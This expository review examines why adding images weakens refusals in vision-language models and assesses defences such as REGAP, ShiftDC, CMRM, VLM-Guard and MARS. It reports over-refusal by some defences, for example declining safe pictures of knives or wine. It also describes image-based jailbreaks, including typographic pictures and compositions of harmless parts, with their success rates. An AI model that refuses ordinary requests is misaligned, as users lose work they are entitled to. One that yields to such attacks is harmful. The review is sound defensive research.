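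REGAP may therefore work partly by making image tokens shorter and more alike, so that the picture has less influence on the answer. LLaVA's scores on general tests are consistent with a small loss of visual detail. They fell on eight of ten benchmarks and rose on two. On questions about text in pictures, the score fell from 58.2 to 55.6. The average drop was small whether taken from the researchers' reported averages, 49.6 and 48.5, or calculated from the ten scores they list, which average 47.1 and 46.5.

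Matching the lengths without pulling the tokens towards one point would be a useful control. Li and colleagues did this by adding a normalisation layer after the adapter. In a model built on Llama 3.2, the average score on general tests rose from 59.0 to 62.0. They didn't test safety, so it is unclear how much of REGAP's benefit comes from length alone.

REGAP's ablations also fit the geometric explanation only in part. Applying the loss to the first three layers or to the last one lowered the unsafe rate for harmful requests with web pictures only to about 63%, compared with 52% for the input layer. With generated pictures, the unsafe rate rose slightly above LLaVA's usual rate. These variants may have failed because the adapter can influence deeper layers only indirectly, through a frozen language model. Applying the loss during instruction tuning sometimes made the model produce useless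 output. Using only some of the 576 image tokens in the loss worked less well than using all of them.

REGAP combined well with other defences. SimCLIP replaces the encoder with one less sensitive to small changes in an image. It lowered the average unsafe rate by 6.2 points alone and by 16.9 points with REGAP, more than the sum of their separate reductions. REGAP therefore has an effect that a more robust encoder doesn't. But the lowest average for any combination was 33.5%, far above the language model's 12.4%, so the paper's claim that combined defences reach the safety of text-only models does not hold for these averages.

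### Matching pictures to their own captions

A year before REGAP, Xu, Pang and colleagues (*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024) tried to match each picture to a description of its content. They collected 20,531 pictures in categories such as blood, guns and alcohol, had a VLM write captions, and instructed three VLMs to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. LLaVA-1.6 refused 12% to 52% of the requests about captions, depending on the category, but less than 2% of those about pictures.

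They then looked for the layers where words of apology, such as "sorry", first gained more probability than any other words. In those layers, the average hidden states of a picture and its caption had a low cosine similarity. Adding the caption's average hidden state to the picture's made the models refuse more often, especially when it was added in those layers. This shows that those layers can trigger a refusal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of geometry, because the added vector also supplies the harmful content as text.

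Their training method, text-guided alignment, adds a loss at every layer. With I, C and R as the average hidden states of the picture, its caption and a related text that the system retrieves from a database, the loss at one layer is

ℓ = −cos(I, C) + log[1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C))]

The first term pulls the picture towards its own caption. The second term shrinks as the picture gets closer to the caption than the retrieved text is, which discourages the model from copying that text. Cosine similarity ignores length, and each picture has a different target, so this loss avoids two of the problems with REGAP's.

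The trained model, built on the same language model as LLaVA-1.6, declined 9% to 31% of the pictures, depending on the category. This was 53% to 77% of the rate at which the language model declined the captions. The trained model's scores on general vision tests stayed about level with those of comparable models.

This is better evidence that matching content matters, but the method changes several things at once. It gives the model a retrieved text with each picture, from a database that includes 5,000 harmful texts. The text isn't the whole explanation, since the trained model declined more pictures than LLaVA-1.5 even without the text, and adding the text to LLaVA-1.5 made little difference. The measure of success is also questionable, because declining to describe a knife or a glass of wine counts as a successful defence when it could equally be over-refusal. The safety test includes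 no harmless pictures of the same objects for comparison.

Later work suggests that the problem persisted and that distance at the adapter explains only part of it. *MMAligner* (2026) found that four open VLMs refused harmful requests 31.6% less often on average when the input included an image. When they did not refuse, their answers usually addressed the harmful intent, so they had not simply missed it.

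*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) compared harmful inputs that a model declined with ones it answered. The image tokens of the answered inputs were less similar to text about unsafe concepts, but the difference was slight in the early layers and grew in later layers. If the adapter were the main point of failure, we would expect a clearer difference from the start.

### Can the gap be useful?

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, argue that some differences between image and text representations are worth keeping. The paper appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in 2026. It gives each coordinate d of CLIP's embeddings a Modality Dominance Score:

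R(d) = average of |x_d| / (|x_d| + |y_d|)

The average covers 10,000 pairs of image embeddings x and text embeddings y. If a coordinate is typically 0.3 for images and 0.1 for text, its score is 0.75. The researchers call coordinates more than one standard deviation above the mean score image-dominant, those more than one standard deviation below it text-dominant, and the rest cross-modal.

The categories have only a little predictive value. Deleting the image-dominant coordinates lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while deleting the same number at random lowered it to 75.7%.

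A safety test gave larger differences. Yan and colleagues altered 50 pictures carrying harmful messages so that selected coordinates of their embeddings moved towards those of harmless pictures. The attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 was 73.3% before the change. It fell to 24.9% when they moved text-dominant coordinates, 35.4% with cross-modal ones, 62.7% with image-dominant ones and 54.3% with random ones.

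Knowing which coordinates differ between modalities can therefore help locate harmful content. But the method makes a harmful picture resemble a harmless one, so, like Safe-CLIP, it could reduce harmful answers without improving the model's judgment of the original picture.

Yan and colleagues' results are compatible with REGAP's, because Yan and colleagues studied individual coordinates of CLIP's embeddings, while REGAP changes distances at the language model's input. Coordinates that specialise in one modality could help a model even while a large offset between modalities harms it.

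### Newer models

The REGAP experiments used LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4, all from 2023. Studies of VLMs from 2025 and 2026 have tested parts of the argument without repeating those experiments. The difference in length persists in Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V, but it is much smaller in the last two than in LLaVA-1.5, so a loss like REGAP's has less to remove.

Adding a picture doesn't make every newer model less safe either. In tests of ten VLMs, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 90.7% of harmful requests as text alone and 76.9% with a harmful picture. But Qwen3-VL-2B declined 85.6% as text alone and 88% to 99% with any picture, even a blank one. Zhang and colleagues also found that a blank image had mixed effects. If the gap causes these shifts, narrowing it could make a model like Qwen3-VL-2B less likely to decline harmful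 requests.

Models that learn from images and text together from the start need a different test. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that developers train all parts of such a model at once, with no frozen stage. REGAP acts during a stage that these models lack, so we can't assume its results apply to them. Some of these models, such as Chameleon, represent pictures and words as tokens from one shared vocabulary. This doesn't guarantee that matching pictures and words get similar embeddings, because a loss that only predicts the next token doesn't compare them.

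## Does an image move the language model's internal state away from recognising harm?

REGAP removed most of the distance at the adapter but barely helped LLaVA decline requests when the harm was in the picture. A picture could still affect whether the model refuses by changing the hidden state, deeper inside the language model, from which it starts its answer. Zou and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B and based their version of the geometric hypothesis on the results: pictures shift the hidden state toward the safe side. Later studies confirm that pictures move hidden states but disagree about whether this hides the harm. In some newer models, the shift is in the opposite direction.

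### Computing a safety direction

At each layer, Zou and colleagues computed a safety direction from the last token's hidden states. Like the refusal direction, it is a difference of means:

s = mean(harmless text) − mean(harmful text)

It points from harmful to harmless, so it is roughly the refusal direction reversed. They calculated the modality-induced shift in the same way, by comparing requests that came with pictures to the same requests with captions instead:

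m = mean(with pictures) − mean(with captions)

A positive cosine similarity between m and s means that pictures move hidden states toward the harmless side.

Suppose the second of two coordinates tracks harm. Harmful text averages (0, 0.8) and harmless text averages (0, −0.8), so s is (0, −1.6). If harmful requests with pictures average (1.2, 0.2), then m is (1.2, −0.6), and its cosine similarity with s is 0.45. Most of this shift is unrelated to harm, but it still moves harmful requests three quarters of the way to the midpoint between harmful and harmless text on the second coordinate.

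Averaging cancels variation in topic and wording that is equally common in both groups, but it keeps every systematic difference between the groups, including those unrelated to harm.

### Shifted or merged

A picture could make it harder for the model to recognise harm by moving all inputs toward the harmless side, or by bringing harmful and harmless inputs closer together. The made-up scores below show the difference. A rule learned on text classifies any input that scores above zero as harmful.

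| Inputs | Average harmful score | Average harmless score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Pictures, shifted | −0.2 | −1.8 | 1.6 |
| Pictures, merged | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Pictures, shifted and merged | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

If pictures only shift the scores, the text rule misses harmful inputs, but a new rule with a threshold of −1 would work as well as the old one did on text. If the scores for harmful and harmless inputs merge, the two averages are nearly equal and individual scores scatter around them, so no threshold works well. Rule B in the earlier example fails because of a shift.

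Zou and colleagues trained linear probes on 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests, each in three versions with different kinds of picture. They kept a fifth of the requests for testing. In the middle layers, the probes' accuracy was roughly as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 90% |
| Pictures | Pictures | 65% |
| Text | Pictures | 60% |

When the researchers tested the text-trained probe on pictures, it classified about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. A shift toward safety would produce this pattern. But with a shift alone, the picture-trained probe would still have scored about 90%, because it could set its own threshold. It scored 65%, which suggests that harmful and harmless requests had also become harder to separate, at least for a linear probe.

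The test set contained only 64 distinct requests, so the 65% could be off by about 12 points in either direction. The drop from 90% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 65% and 60% could be.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

Even a highly accurate probe may track some property other than harm. Zou and colleagues took their harmful requests from a safety benchmark and their harmless ones from LLaVA's training data, and these sources differ in style as well as in harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for malicious requests in text models had learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. Simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well, and the probes did poorly on data unlike their training data.

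If Zou and colleagues' text probe partly detected trigger words, its errors on pictures have a simpler explanation. Moving the harmful content into a picture removes those words from the prompt, so the probe would classify the request as safe. This would look like a shift toward safety even if the model represented the harm just as clearly as before.

Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a probe trained on too few examples can fit irrelevant features and miss a distinction that is present. The picture probe was trained on only 256 distinct requests, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states contain 4,096 numbers. The text probe had equally few examples and did much better, so the small sample isn't the whole explanation.

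The picture probe's low score is also surprising. In two of the three versions, the harmful requests came with generated pictures and the harmless ones with photographs, so a probe could have scored well just by telling these apart, without detecting harm.

### When a caption changes more than the modality

An incomplete caption can produce what looks like a modality effect. Suppose a photograph of a chef holding a knife in a restaurant kitchen is captioned "a man holding a knife". The caption omits the man's job and the kitchen, so the text seems more dangerous than the picture, and m points toward safety. A caption that leaves out a hazard pushes m the other way and could hide a real shift toward safety.

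In this study, the model under test also wrote the captions, so the text version starts with an interpretation of the picture already in words. When given the picture itself, the model has to interpret it and begin its answer without first writing a description. Some of the measured shift may come from the lack of that description rather than from the modality.

One of Zou and colleagues' comparisons avoids both problems. They added a blank image to harmful requests that already contained the captions, so the words stayed the same. The hidden states still moved toward the safe side, which suggests that the mere presence of an image shifts them in these models.

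### Requests sorted by outcome

Zou and colleagues also split the harmful requests with pictures by whether the model had answered them. The cosine similarity between the modality-induced shift and the safety direction was above 0.7 for answered requests and below 0.2 for declined ones. They conclude that a stronger shift in the safety direction makes a harmful request more likely to succeed.

Sorting the requests by outcome weakens that conclusion. The last token's hidden state probably already reflects whether the model is about to answer. With text, the model tends to answer harmless requests and decline harmful ones, so the safety direction also points from "about to decline" to "about to answer". Answered requests would lie further along it whatever led the model to answer. The same cosines could arise if the model recognised the harm and answered anyway.

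The numbers may also depend on each group's size, because they describe the groups' averages. Suppose every request moves by 1 toward safety and by 3 in its own random direction. The cosine similarity with the safety direction is 0.32 for a single request. Averaging over more requests cancels more of the random movement, so the similarity rises to about 0.71 for nine requests and 0.96 for a hundred. A smaller group would therefore tend to have a lower score even if its requests had moved just as far toward safety.

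### Safety Geometry Collapse

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, find that non-text inputs compress the separation between harmful and harmless inputs in a model's hidden states. They call this Safety Geometry Collapse. They analyse a refusal direction aligned with text and a drift direction, along which hidden states move when content arrives in a form other than text. They measure how well the refusal direction still separates harmful from harmless inputs, which they call conditional refusal separability. Stronger drift went with weaker separability and a higher attack success rate.

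This correlation could arise without drift causing the failures. For example, an unusual picture might both move the hidden state a long way and be hard to interpret. To test for causation, Guo and colleagues shifted hidden states by a fixed amount in the opposite direction to the estimated drift. This restored separability and made the models safer. Restored separability is better evidence than a rise in refusals alone, because pushing a model toward refusal would also make it decline harmless requests.

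The result also suggests that information about harm survives the drift. Subtracting the same vector from every hidden state can't increase the distance between harmful and harmless inputs at that layer. In the table of made-up scores, it could turn the last row into the "merged" row, but it couldn't recover the scores for text. If the correction was the same for every input, the separation must have returned as later layers processed the corrected states, and those layers could only recover a distinction that was still present somewhere in the hidden states. Guo and colleagues report that models recover their ability to recognise harm in these later layers. They call this self-rectification and base their repair method, adaptive drift correction, on it.

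### Comparing the shift with a random change

Any large change to a hidden state might affect refusals, so researchers learn more from an intervention if they compare it with a random change of the same size. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* reports this comparison for five VLMs at three layers each. The researchers subtracted the average change that a harmless picture causes in the hidden state.

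One test used 63 harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had declined as text. When the requests came with pictures from known attacks, the model declined only 10. Subtracting the average change at a middle layer raised the number declined to 39, while using a random change instead left it at 10. Across all models and layers, subtracting the average change clearly outperformed the random change in 13 of 15 cases.

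Harmless images and attack images moved hidden states in similar directions. The cosine similarity between the two average shifts was 0.95 at LLaVA-1.5-7B's middle layer and at least 0.75 in every other case. In LLaVA, the attack images moved the states further. This suggests that much of the shift comes from having an image at all, and that the image's content affects how far the states move.

The size of the effect on refusals is much less certain. The researchers first identified refusals by typical phrases, and on this measure the subtraction raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average increase was only 8 points. The judge also counted indirect refusals, and found that the models had already declined 81% to 95% of the requests with pictures before the intervention. The average change still outperformed the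 random one in 13 cases, so there is still evidence of a causal effect, but most of the apparent failures to refuse depend on how the researchers counted refusals. Zou and colleagues also identified refusals by keywords, so some of the requests they counted as answered may have received indirect refusals.

### Harmful requests can stay separate

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, found that VLMs' hidden states clearly separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, even when the inputs include images. The hidden states also separate the harmful inputs that the models answered from those they refused. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the harm but fail to refuse.

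Wei and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the choice of model doesn't explain why their results differ. The choice of layer probably doesn't either, because Zou and colleagues found poor separation even in the deeper layers, while Wei and colleagues could separate answered from declined requests in the middle and deep layers. Layers do matter for interventions, since the effect in the cross-architecture audit grew from the early to the late layers in all five models.

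The more important difference is where the harm appears. Wei and colleagues' comparison used requests that stated the harm in the typed text and added a picture. In Zou and colleagues' requests, the typed text was harmless on its own and the harm was in the picture. The words alone could account for the separation of Wei and colleagues' inputs in the hidden states, so their result doesn't show that hidden states represent harm in pictures. Both findings could be correct if LLaVA's hidden states represent harm stated in text but often fail to represent harm shown in a picture.

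Wei and colleagues did include less explicit harms when they compared answered with declined requests. They scored hidden states along a single direction, and in the middle and deep layers, an answered request scored higher than a declined one more than 85% of the time. However, this compares two outcomes for harmful requests, not harmful requests with harmless ones. As with Zou and colleagues' groups, we expect the state just before a response to reflect whether the model will answer or decline.

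A better test would use harm that neither the picture nor the text reveals on its own. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes such a probe, which starts with 167 pairs in which the picture and the request are each harmless alone but harmful together. The researchers then replace the picture, the request or both with harmless substitutes, and the probe has to tell the original pairs from the altered ones. Trigger words alone aren't enough, because some altered pairs keep the original request.

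A probe could still succeed by adding up separate clues. If the original picture and the original request each add 1 to its score, the original pair scores 2 and the altered pairs score at most 1. A threshold of 1.5 then separates them, even if the model never worked out what the two mean together. *Compositional Unalignment* therefore matters most for distinguishing these separate effects from their interaction, ξ. With h as the average hidden state, the interaction is

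ξ = h(both originals) − h(original picture only) − h(original request only) + h(neither)

If the picture and the request only contribute separate clues, ξ is zero.

### Newer models can lean toward refusal

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a refusal direction from text for Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL 3.5-8B and Gemma 3-4B, and compared it with hidden states for safe and unsafe pictures from the Safe-CLIP dataset. The direction separated the two kinds of picture poorly. In Gemma 3, hidden states for both safe and unsafe pictures leaned strongly toward refusal, the opposite of what Zou and colleagues found in LLaVA.

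Gemma 3's hidden states fell on the refusal side of a text-based boundary for most of the pictures, but the model declined to describe only 0.1% of the safe ones and 18.2% of the unsafe ones. So we can't infer what a model will do just from which side of such a boundary its hidden states fall on.

D'Incà and colleagues then subtracted the average hidden state for plain pictures in random colours. This increased the separation between safe and unsafe pictures in all three models. In Gemma 3, unsafe pictures now leaned toward refusal and safe ones leaned away from it.

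The size of the increase partly reflects the measure, which compares cosine similarities with the refusal direction. Suppose this direction is the second coordinate, an unsafe picture is at (10, 6) and a safe one is at (10, 4). Their cosine similarities with the refusal direction are 0.51 and 0.37, a difference of 0.14. Subtracting (10, 5) from both leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarities are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. The pictures' positions along the refusal direction differ by 2 both before and after the subtraction. The difference in cosine similarity grows because the subtraction removes the large component they share.

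The initially poor separation therefore doesn't mean that the models had lost the distinction. In Gemma 3, using plain pictures, which contain nothing harmful, as a reference point put safe and unsafe pictures on the correct sides. This supports the idea of a shift that affects all pictures, although in a different direction than in LLaVA.

### Registering a harm and acting on it

Behaviour can also help distinguish a shift from a merger. In their experiments with blank images, Zhang and colleagues measured how well models distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and separately how readily they declined requests of either kind. They used two quantities from signal detection theory:

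d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests a model declines, F is the share of harmless requests it declines, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a higher c means it declines less readily.

Adding a blank image made one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B much more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, but the model still distinguished between them about as well as before. With text only, it declined 61.8% of harmful requests and 20.9% of harmless ones. With a blank image, it declined 29.3% and 4.8%. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.1 in both cases, while the bias towards answering (c) rises from about 0.25 to 1.1.

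The threshold changed more than the separation in 16 of the 22 model settings. Separation showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in 8 and rose in 3. So when the harm is in the words, adding a blank image often changes how cautious a model is without making it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Another version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on different data, declined 71.9% of harmless requests when given a blank image, up from 56.8%. Since the two versions share an architecture, architecture alone doesn't determine which way an image shifts a model's decisions.

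Zhang and colleagues also tested where the image takes effect by placing it after the request. These models process tokens from left to right, so the image couldn't change the hidden states of the request's tokens, but it still changed how often the models declined. The image therefore affected the decision after the model had processed the request. Blocking later positions from using information from the image tokens removed all or part of the effect in four of five models, and the result for the fifth was unclear.

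Researchers took the change that an image causes in one model's hidden states and added it to the hidden states of text-only requests. The model then refused 21 more requests out of every 100. When they removed the change from requests with images, the model refused 17 fewer out of every 100. A random change of the same size had neither effect. Like the cross-architecture audit, this experiment shows that a shift caused by an image can change how often a model refuses, but here the shift made the model more cautious.

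These experiments used harmful words and blank images, so they don't test whether models register harm in an image. *V-DEAL* (2026) provides some evidence by measuring how far hidden states lay along a refusal direction in six models that take video. Harmless questions with harmful footage generally scored higher than harmless questions alone, but usually lower than harmful questions in text. The models seem to have registered the harm in the footage, but more weakly than harm in words. The comparison didn't include harmless footage, so part of the increase could come from adding any video at all.

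A weak signal would fit the finding in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that harmful pictures rarely lead to refusals when the question is harmless. It could also help explain why models in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* often detected a hazard in a picture but still classified the picture as safe.

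## Can correcting the shift at run time restore the model's judgment?

If pictures shift a model's hidden states in a way that makes it less careful, developers could try to undo the shift while the model runs. This kind of steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and needs little or no training. In the experiments on drift, counteracting the shift made harmful and harmless inputs easier to separate again, which suggests that steering could work.

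A repair has restored judgment only if the model gets better at telling harmful pictures from harmless ones, which a lower attack success rate alone doesn't prove. A good test therefore includes both kinds of picture.

### How ShiftDC works

Zou and colleagues presented their method, ShiftDC, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It follows these steps for each request that comes with a picture:

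1. The VLM writes a caption for the picture, based on the request.
2. The model processes the request once with the picture and once with the caption. This gives two hidden states for the last token, x_pic and x_cap.
3. The difference m = x_pic − x_cap is the modality-induced shift for this request.
4. ShiftDC projects m onto the safety direction s, which points from harmful to harmless text.
5. It subtracts only that part of the shift, and the later layers continue from the corrected state.

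In one line:

x̂ = x_pic − [(m · s) / ‖s‖²] · s

In the earlier example, the second coordinate tracks harm and s is (0, −1.6). The caption version of a harmful request is at (0, 0.8) and the picture version is at (1.2, 0.2), so m is (1.2, −0.6). The fraction is 0.96 / 2.56 = 0.375, and the part to subtract is (0, −0.6). The corrected state is (1.2, 0.8). Its harm coordinate is back at 0.8, and the first coordinate, which stands for everything else the picture contributed, hasn't changed.

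However, ShiftDC would not fix Rule B. In that example, the harmful image and the harmful text have the same harm coordinate, so m is (1.2, 0), at right angles to s. ShiftDC therefore subtracts nothing, and Rule B still classifies the harmful image as benign. ShiftDC only corrects shifts along the line between harmful and harmless text, so it can't correct a rule that depends on modality.

Taking the dot product of both sides of the formula with s gives x̂ · s = x_cap · s, so the corrected state has exactly the caption's position along the safety direction. If the caption of a kitchen photograph leaves out a child reaching for a hot pan, the corrected safety score won't reflect the child either. In a plot by Zou and colleagues, harmful and harmless requests separate after the correction. The captions were already separable along s, so the corrected states had to be separable too, whether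 or not the hidden states for the pictures carried any information about harm.

### What ShiftDC achieved

The main test used harmful requests in three picture formats. The attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B were as follows, compared with 49.2% for text alone:

| Picture format | No defence | ECSO | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 45.4% | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Pictures of printed words | 69.3% | 43.0% | 39.7% |
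| Both combined | 70.5% | 48.8% | 43.6% |

ECSO is an earlier defence in which the model checks its own answer and, if the answer seems unsafe, answers again using a caption in place of the picture. For pictures of printed words, ECSO's improvement was 26.3 points, compared with 29.6 for ShiftDC. Turning the picture into text may therefore account for much of ShiftDC's benefit.

Generated pictures caused no deficit, since LLaVA answered a smaller share of those requests than of the text ones, but ShiftDC still lowered the rate. In all five VLMs tested, the rate for every picture format ended up below the model's own rate for text, so ShiftDC does more than restore how a model behaves with text. One likely reason is that it moves the hidden state toward that of a request with a caption, not that of the plain text request. A caption that the model writes with the request in mind could make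 the harm more explicit than the request does.

These averages cover 13 categories of request, and the correction's effect varied widely among them. The paper gives LLaVA's results for eight, including hate speech, fraud and physical harm. In those eight, the average rate fell from 53% to 10% for pictures of printed words and from 18% to 8% for generated pictures. The overall averages imply that the other five categories still averaged 86% to 88% after the correction. LLaVA also answered about 92% of the text requests in those five, so there was little caution for ShiftDC to restore.

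Because the researchers identified refusals by keywords, these rates may overstate the improvement, as keyword counts did in the cross-architecture audit.

ShiftDC had little effect on the models' general ability. On MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions about pictures, LLaVA's score fell from 30.5 to 30.4 with ShiftDC and to 25.4 with ECSO. The other VLMs lost at most 1.2 points with ShiftDC. The share of harmless requests that the models misclassified as unsafe changed by −0.4 to +1.6 percentage points. But these requests came from general tests and training data, so they don't show how ShiftDC handles harmless pictures that resemble harmful ones, such as a knife in a cooking lesson.

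In the closest thing to a test of judgment, Zou and colleagues asked each VLM to classify requests as safe or unsafe. After the correction, accuracy on requests with pictures rose to about the level for text. Because the test included both safe and unsafe requests, it is better evidence than refusals alone. However, the two kinds came from different sources, as in the probe experiments, so style could have helped the models tell them apart.

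The researchers also examined AdaShield, which adds a warning to the prompt telling the model to check for harm. In most layers, the warning moved the hidden states of both safe and unsafe requests toward the harmful side, which helps explain why such warnings can make models refuse safe requests. ShiftDC avoids this uniform shift by computing a separate correction for each request, but this requires writing a caption and processing the request a second time.

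### ShiftDC often fails on newer models

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) evaluates ShiftDC on four newer VLMs, with eight safety tests for each. ShiftDC lowered the rate of unsafe answers in 13 of the 32 comparisons and raised it in 18. On the benchmark that Zou and colleagues used, it cut InternVL2-8B's rate from 69.6% to 47.1%, barely changed the rates for Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's from 43.1% to 47.7%.

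With ShiftDC, Qwen3-VL-8B did worst on requests in which the picture and the text are each harmless alone but dangerous together, where its rate of unsafe answers rose from 56.7% to 86.5%. ShiftDC also damaged general ability in one model, cutting Gemma-3-12B's score on the MME benchmark from 2,111 to 1,479. Xiao and colleagues tested ShiftDC as a competitor to their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a mixed pattern.

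Another possible explanation is that ShiftDC's formula removes the shift along s whichever way it points. If a picture raises the harm coordinate from 0.8 to 1.2, ShiftDC moves it back to 0.8 and removes useful caution. This could matter for models such as Gemma 3, in which pictures move hidden states toward refusal. ShiftDC raised the rate of unsafe answers in all four models when the typed text was harmful, which is consistent with this explanation.

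### Removing all of the shift, or only some of it

CMRM, which Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, introduced, estimates the shift without a caption. It compares the hidden state for a request alone, h_text, with the state for the same request and a meaningless image, h_blank. It then adds the difference to the state for the request with its real picture:

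h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

The strength α is usually 1. One version calculates the difference for each request. Another needs less computation because it uses a single stored direction, the one along which the differences in a dataset vary most.

If a meaningless image moves the hidden state by (1.2, 0), CMRM would subtract that shift from the harmful image's hidden state. This would move the harmful image from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.6, 0.8), where the harmful text is, and Rule B would classify it correctly. But CMRM would not remove a shift that depends on what a picture shows, because that shift can't be measured with an image that has no content.

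CMRM reduced the share of harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered unsafely from 61.5% to 5.4% with the stored direction, and to 3.2% with a separate correction for each request. The rate was 1.9% when the same requests were given as text alone. However, the harm was in the typed requests, and the images were ordinary photographs. Even a meaningless image raised the uncorrected rate to 56.9%. The experiment therefore shows that CMRM can counteract the effect of adding an image, but it doesn't test whether CMRM helps a model recognise harm in one.

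The correction slightly lowered accuracy on science questions, from 68.0% to about 66%. It also had to cover nearly the whole model. In a separate comparison, changing all 32 layers left 4.3% of LLaVA's answers unsafe, while changing only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9%. Applying the correction at a strength of 2 moved hidden states so far from their usual range that the model malfunctioned.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) base the correction in *VLM-GUARD* on harm instead of modality. They applied singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a table of numbers, to the hidden states of 64 harmful and 64 harmless text requests. This gave them the directions that best capture the differences between those states. VLM-Guard first removes these directions from the last token's hidden state. If the state was on the harmful side, the method also pushes it further toward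 that side, which makes a refusal more likely.

In the two-dimensional example, the harm direction is (0, 1), so removing it in the first step moves both the harmful and benign images to (0.6, 0) and makes them identical. The second step can restore the distinction only by checking the state from before the removal. If the picture has already moved harmful content to the harmless side, the check misses it and the extra push never happens. VLM-Guard should therefore work best when the model still detects the harm but doesn't act on it.

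VLM-Guard cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 34% to 6% for harmful text with a blank image, and from 72% to 6% for requests that need both picture and text. It also cut the rate for text alone from 15% to 4%, so it made the model more cautious in general. The main results cover only harmful requests and measure answer quality by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. A fluent refusal of a harmless request could score well, so these results can't rule out over-refusal.

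*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* presents ReGap, a method that adjusts how strongly it corrects the drift for each input. ReGap is unrelated to the REGAP training loss for adapters. It bases the adjustment on the strength of self-rectification, the recovery that follows a correction, which it uses as a sign of how harmful the model takes the input to be. The paper reports much better safety with no loss of general ability.

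An adaptive correction could avoid some of the over-refusal that a fixed one would cause. But it still relies on the model to detect harm, so it should help less when the model misses the hazard altogether.

The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it estimates | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftDC | The shift between a picture and its caption | Removes the part along the safety direction | A caption and an extra pass through the model |
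| CMRM | The shift that a meaningless image causes | Removes the whole shift, in all layers | Two extra passes per request, or a stored direction |
| VLM-Guard | The directions that separate harmful from harmless text | Removes them, then pushes inputs that read as harmful toward refusal | A set of labeled text requests; unknown over-refusal |
| Adaptive drift correction | The drift, and how harmful the model takes the input to be | Removes drift by an amount that varies with the input | No retraining; calculations at run time |

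### Using refusal directions from text on pictures

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction computed only from text can make a model decline harmful pictures. They first amplified each hidden state's component along the direction:

h̄ = h + α(h · d)d

Here d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Applying the formula made the models decline more unsafe pictures than safe ones in the vast majority of layers in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5. The direction therefore carries over from text to pictures, at least in part. But the models also declined many safe pictures. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model declined 96.4% of safe pictures. Pictures in general lean toward refusal at that layer, and the formula amplifies this lean whether or not a picture is harmful.

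Their remedy, MARS, has four parts. It subtracts μ, the average hidden state for plain coloured pictures, so that the lean common to all pictures drops out. It then acts only if what remains points toward refusal:

s = max(0, (h − μ) · d) · d

The third part sets the step size. MARS measures the distance from the centred hidden state to two averages, one for text requests that the model declined and one for those it answered. It then moves the state along d by the smaller distance. The fourth part picks a single layer, using scores that are higher for layers where the direction works well on new text and where harmless text lies well within the harmless side.

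The size of the step doesn't depend on how harmful the input seems. If the distances are 3 and 5, MARS moves the state by 3 whether its score along d was 0.01 or 2. The gate only turns the step on or off, so a harmless picture just over the threshold gets the full step. This may be one reason some over-refusal remains.

The researchers asked five VLMs to caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures from the Safe-CLIP data. The last column of the table applies the d′ formula from signal detection theory to the published refusal rates, to separate better discrimination from greater caution:

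| Model | Safe pictures it declined | Unsafe pictures it declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | 2.2 → 2.1 |
| Molmo2 | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.2 → 1.9 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 1.4 → 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 2.0 → 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 2.3 → 2.5 |

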